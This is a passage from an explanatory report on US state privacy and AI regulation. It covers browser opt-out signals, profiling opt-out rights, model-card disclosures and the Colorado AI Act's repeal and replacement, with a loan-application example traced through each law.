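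PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets for school sports, was fined $1.1 million. The law firm White & Case concluded from the fine that a single advertising campaign without a proper opt-out is enough to make a company liable.

Regulators focus on GPC partly because they can easily check whether a website honours it, a privacy officer told Bloomberg Government in *California Pushes Companies to Bolster Data Sharing Opt Outs*. They can't see from outside what a vendor does with the data it receives. The fines may therefore be better evidence of broken opt-outs than of problems with the vendor contracts that Desai's interviewees spent so much effort on.

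Few people can use GPC unless their browser offers it. California's Opt Me Out Act, signed on 8 October 2025, will require browser developers to include an opt-out signal like GPC from 1 January 2027, according to Anderson and McCulloh's *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights* (2026). The Markup, in *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025), expects the law to help people nationwide. How much it helps will depend on whether their state makes companies obey the signal.

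On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) began formal rulemaking on these signals, with comments due by 20 January 2027. The proposed rules would name GPC and require businesses to honour a signal before they load any tracker used to sell or share data. They would also clarify how signals apply to cookie syncing, in which companies match their separate identifiers for the same person.

In one example from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a customer sends an opt-out signal while logged in to a shop's website, then logs in later from a device that doesn't send it. The shop must not treat the missing signal as permission to sell the customer's data. A customer who isn't logged in gets less protection, because the shop may be able to link the opt-out only to the browser that sent the signal.

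## Automated decisions, AI transparency and the Colorado AI Act

State privacy laws regulated some uses of AI before any state had a general AI law. They did so through rules on profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Virginia's 2021 law let people opt out of profiling used in important decisions, and most later comprehensive laws copied this right. The law firm Mintz (2026) groups Colorado's AI legislation with these laws, as regulation of AI's effects on people rather than of the technology itself.

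These provisions typically require a company to complete a data protection assessment before it starts risky profiling and, if a person objects, to stop profiling them for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether they get a job or a home. Both duties apply whether or not the company calls its software AI.

Desai wrote little about these provisions. In the IAPP article on the duty of care, Desai and Castic list "certain profiling or automatic decision-making" among the uses that call for an assessment. They add that many states let people opt out of "certain automated decision processes". They don't say which decisions count.

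### A loan application under the Colorado Privacy Act

The Colorado Privacy Act lets people opt out of profiling used in certain decisions, including lending. But it exempts financial institutions already covered by federal financial privacy law. Someone in Denver who applies to a bank for a car loan therefore can't use the Act to stop software from scoring the application based on their income, debts and payment history. Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI* lists financial institutions among the organisations outside the privacy law.

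Most lenders are financial institutions in this sense, so the right does little for borrowers. It matters more in other areas the Act names, such as housing, where a large rental company that screened tenants with similar software would have to comply.

If the lender had no exemption, it would first have to complete a data protection assessment of the scoring, covering risks such as unfair treatment and financial injury. It would have to tell applicants about the profiling and how to opt out. If an applicant opted out, the lender would have to decide that application without using the score.

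Under a large exception in Colorado's privacy regulations, a company can refuse an opt-out if an employee meaningfully considers the data or the score and has the authority to change the result, as long as the company explains this to the consumer. A lender whose loan officers properly read every file could therefore keep scoring everyone. A rejected applicant could correct wrong data but couldn't use the privacy law to demand a new decision. Federal credit law would be more useful to the applicant because it makes lenders explain refusals.

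### The same application in Iowa, Indiana and Minnesota

Iowa's statute has no right to opt out of profiling and requires no assessments. Indiana's statute requires assessments and lets people opt out of profiling used in decisions on lending, housing and jobs, among others. But both states exempt financial institutions, so Indiana's opt-out doesn't help someone applying to a bank. Since January 2026, a letting company has had to honour a tenant's opt-out in Indiana but not in Iowa.

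Minnesota passed its privacy law in May 2024, after Desai's fellowship, and it took effect in July 2025. It goes further than Colorado's because it gives people rights after a decision. They can question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, find out what they could have done to get a different decision. They can also review the data used and, if it was wrong, have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. Minnesota also exempts banks and credit unions, so these rights don't help most borrowers either.

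The IAPP's privacy chart covers automated decisions in one column, "right against automated decision-making", which marks Indiana as having an opt-out and is blank for Iowa. Those entries are accurate, but they don't show which decisions the right covers, whether it still applies when a human reviews the decision, or that banks are exempt. The chart also has no separate column for a right to be told the reasons for a decision, like Minnesota's.

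### Desai's article on model cards

Desai's main writing on AI was about transparency. The IAPP's *5 things to know about AI model cards* (2023) introduced privacy staff to the short documents that developers publish with their models. Researchers had proposed model cards in 2018, but no law required them yet.

The article lists what researchers thought a card should contain:

- **Model details:** the developer, version, type of model, training method and licence.
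- **Intended use:** the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses outside that scope.
- **Performance:** how well the model works for different groups of people and in different conditions.
- **Training data:** where the data came from and how it is distributed.
- **Quantitative analysis:** possible biases and limits.
- **Ethical considerations:** risks to privacy and fairness, with recommendations for further testing.

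The card for a model that evaluates voter demographics, for example, would give results by race, sex and location, and for combinations of these. A company considering buying the model could use the card as a specification sheet, and its privacy staff could use it to check whether the model uses sensitive data.

Desai compared four companies' documents. The model card for Llama 2, a language model Meta released with Microsoft in 2023, was in the appendix of a research paper and included the model's carbon footprint. OpenAI's card for GPT-3 covered the model's data, performance and biases, and linked to a feedback form. Google's card for its face detection model was easier for a layperson to follow. It illustrated each limitation with a picture, such as a blurry photo of a woman whose face the model might miss, and let readers test the model on their own images. IBM's AI Factsheet contained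 similar information but was mainly a tool for managing a company's models from development to use.

The article introduces model cards but also criticises them. Desai thought they mostly suited developers and researchers, although they are supposed to serve everyone. Desai compared them to privacy "nutrition labels", which researchers had designed in 2009 to tell consumers how organisations use their data. Desai also doubted that one page could explain a complex model.

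Desai's sharpest criticism was that cards often summarised training data as "publicly available". Readers who aren't specialists may not know that such data can include private records made public by a breach or poor access controls. Desai warned that cards could become "a crutch to check the box on organizational accountability".

Desai names no model trained on leaked records, so the article identifies a gap in disclosure but doesn't show that anyone was harmed. Desai could have cited GPT-4 as a stronger example, since OpenAI had released it in March 2023 with a report that gave no details of how the company built the training data set.

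### What developers must disclose in 2026

California now requires some of this disclosure. Its Assembly Bill 2013 and Senate Bill 53 both took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024).

Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to post a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. Desai thought model cards left a similar question unanswered. But developers can answer with a general statement and don't have to say whether any of the data came from a breach, so Desai's worry about box-ticking still applies.

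Senate Bill 53 applies to developers of the most computationally demanding models. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and any restrictions. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can publish this information in a model card, a document that was voluntary in 2023 and can now be used to meet a legal requirement.

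### The Colorado AI Act of 2024

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) on 17 May 2024. Desai had left the IAPP by then and does not appear to have published anything on the Act since.

The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make a consequential decision about a person or are a substantial factor in one. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) compared these consequential decisions to those in state privacy laws, since both concern access to things like education, jobs and financial services. The Act mainly targeted algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful treatment or impact that disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) pointed out that this included unintentional discrimination.

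Both developers, who make the systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. In the loan example, the software company would be the developer and the bank the deployer.

The software company would have had to give the bank documentation about the software. If the company learned that the software had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers, according to JD Supra's *Understanding the Colorado AI Act*. The bank would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the software's impact every year and after any substantial change, and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general.

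An applicant would have had a right to notice before the bank used the software. If the bank refused them, it would have owed them a statement of reasons, a chance to correct their data and, if feasible, an appeal to a human, according to a Future of Privacy Forum brief. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Companies also had what the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, called "strong safe harbors", including a presumption that a company that followed the rules had taken reasonable care.

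### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

None of these duties took effect. The Act was due to start on 1 February 2026, but at a special session in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing the Act, arguing that it was unconstitutional, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Scace reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

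Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, four days later. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law repeals the 2024 provisions and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The law firm Davis Polk notes that the replacement leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. It mostly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and give them some recourse afterwards.

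### The loan under the 2026 Act

The new Act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), technology does this when its output is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The Act covers lending, among other areas, and has no general exemption for banks, so the score in the loan example would count if it helped decide who got a loan.

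The software company must give the bank what amounts to a model card, with the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data. It must also explain how to use and monitor the system and tell the bank about material updates. Unlike Desai's examples, this document doesn't have to be public.

The bank must tell applicants that it uses the technology, which it can do with a prominent notice near the application form. If the bank refuses the loan, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also offer a simple way to request more information, including the software's name and developer and the types and sources of the data. The bank can use the notice it already sends under federal credit law if that notice contains everything the Colorado Act requires.

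The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong data and have the decision reconsidered, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained person with authority to override it. The applicant can correct a wrong income figure but can't demand a change to the score, because the Act exempts scores, predictions and opinions from correction.

Consumers' right to correct data held by a bank may be uncertain. The 2026 Act ties this right to the correction right in the Colorado Privacy Act. It lifts some of that law's exemptions for corrections, but not the exemption for financial institutions. In *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*, the Future of Privacy Forum asked the attorney general to ease tensions between the two laws, including over consumer rights.

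| | Colorado Privacy Act | Colorado AI Act (never in force) | 2026 Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds a bank | No | Yes, unless its regulator has equivalent rules | Yes |
| Duties before the decision | Assessment, notice | Reasonable care, risk programme, yearly assessment, notice | Notice |
| Applicant can opt out of scoring | Yes, unless a human is meaningfully involved | No new right | No |
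| Applicant's rights after a refusal | Correction | Reasons, correction, human review if feasible | Account of the software's role, correction, human review if commercially reasonable |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The 2024 Act would have required developers and deployers to look for discrimination before anyone was turned down. The 2026 Act doesn't, and this is the biggest loss for applicants, because someone refused a loan can rarely tell whether the software disadvantages a whole group, whereas a lender that tests it might find out. Discrimination remains illegal under other Colorado laws. The 2026 Act sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer, and it voids contract terms that would shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto the other party.

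Enforcement may be light at first. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Act gives individuals no new right to sue. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the Act would require 0.4 of a full-time post.

### The unfinished rules

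Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. His office published a draft on 11 August 2026, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and revised it in October. No final version had appeared by early December. The signed text does not make the Act's 1 January effective date conditional on the rules being ready, although Davis Polk wrote that the Act takes effect then only if they are.

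The August draft would have barred human reviewers from using automated decision-making technology in their reviews, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. A loan officer reconsidering a refusal would have to work through the file without a second automated score. This would make the review more independent but also slower and more expensive, so lenders could argue that it was not commercially reasonable.

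The US Chamber of Commerce's letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), asked for companies to have at least twelve months after the final rules to adjust. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" during the adjustment period, and Crenshaw objected that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

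### The IAPP's analysis and its tracker of AI bills

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, Desai's co-author on the 2022 white paper, wrote the IAPP's analysis of the new Act. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the Act with California's regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day.

California's rules apply only if software substantially replaces human judgement. They don't cover a lender whose loan officer understands the software's score, reviews it with other relevant information and can change the decision. Colorado's law would still cover that lender if the score affected the outcome. It also has no minimum company size and includes non-profits, while California's rules apply only to businesses that meet the thresholds in the state's privacy law.

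Where California's rules apply, they generally give people more control than Colorado's new Act does. With some exceptions, a business must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Colorado's Act has no opt-out.

Zweifel-Keegan and David Botero, a later Westin Fellow, are the named contributors to the IAPP's tracker of state AI bills. The IAPP first published it on 23 May 2024, six days after Polis signed the Colorado AI Act. It works like the privacy tracker, but its cells show whether a duty falls on developers, deployers or distributors. It also puts companion bills in one row, which avoids some of the privacy chart's double counting.

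The IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), a chart dated 3 March, has 55 rows of active bills. It leaves out bills that cover only government or a single sector, such as New York City's law on hiring software. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) used a broader definition and counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025. In *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan described the 2026 sessions as the busiest yet for AI proposals.

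The March chart lists eight signed laws from five states. Colorado's 2024 Act, which no company ever had to follow, has marks in eight of the twelve columns, and no other law has marks in more than three. It was also the only one that the IAPP classed as specifically about automated decisions.
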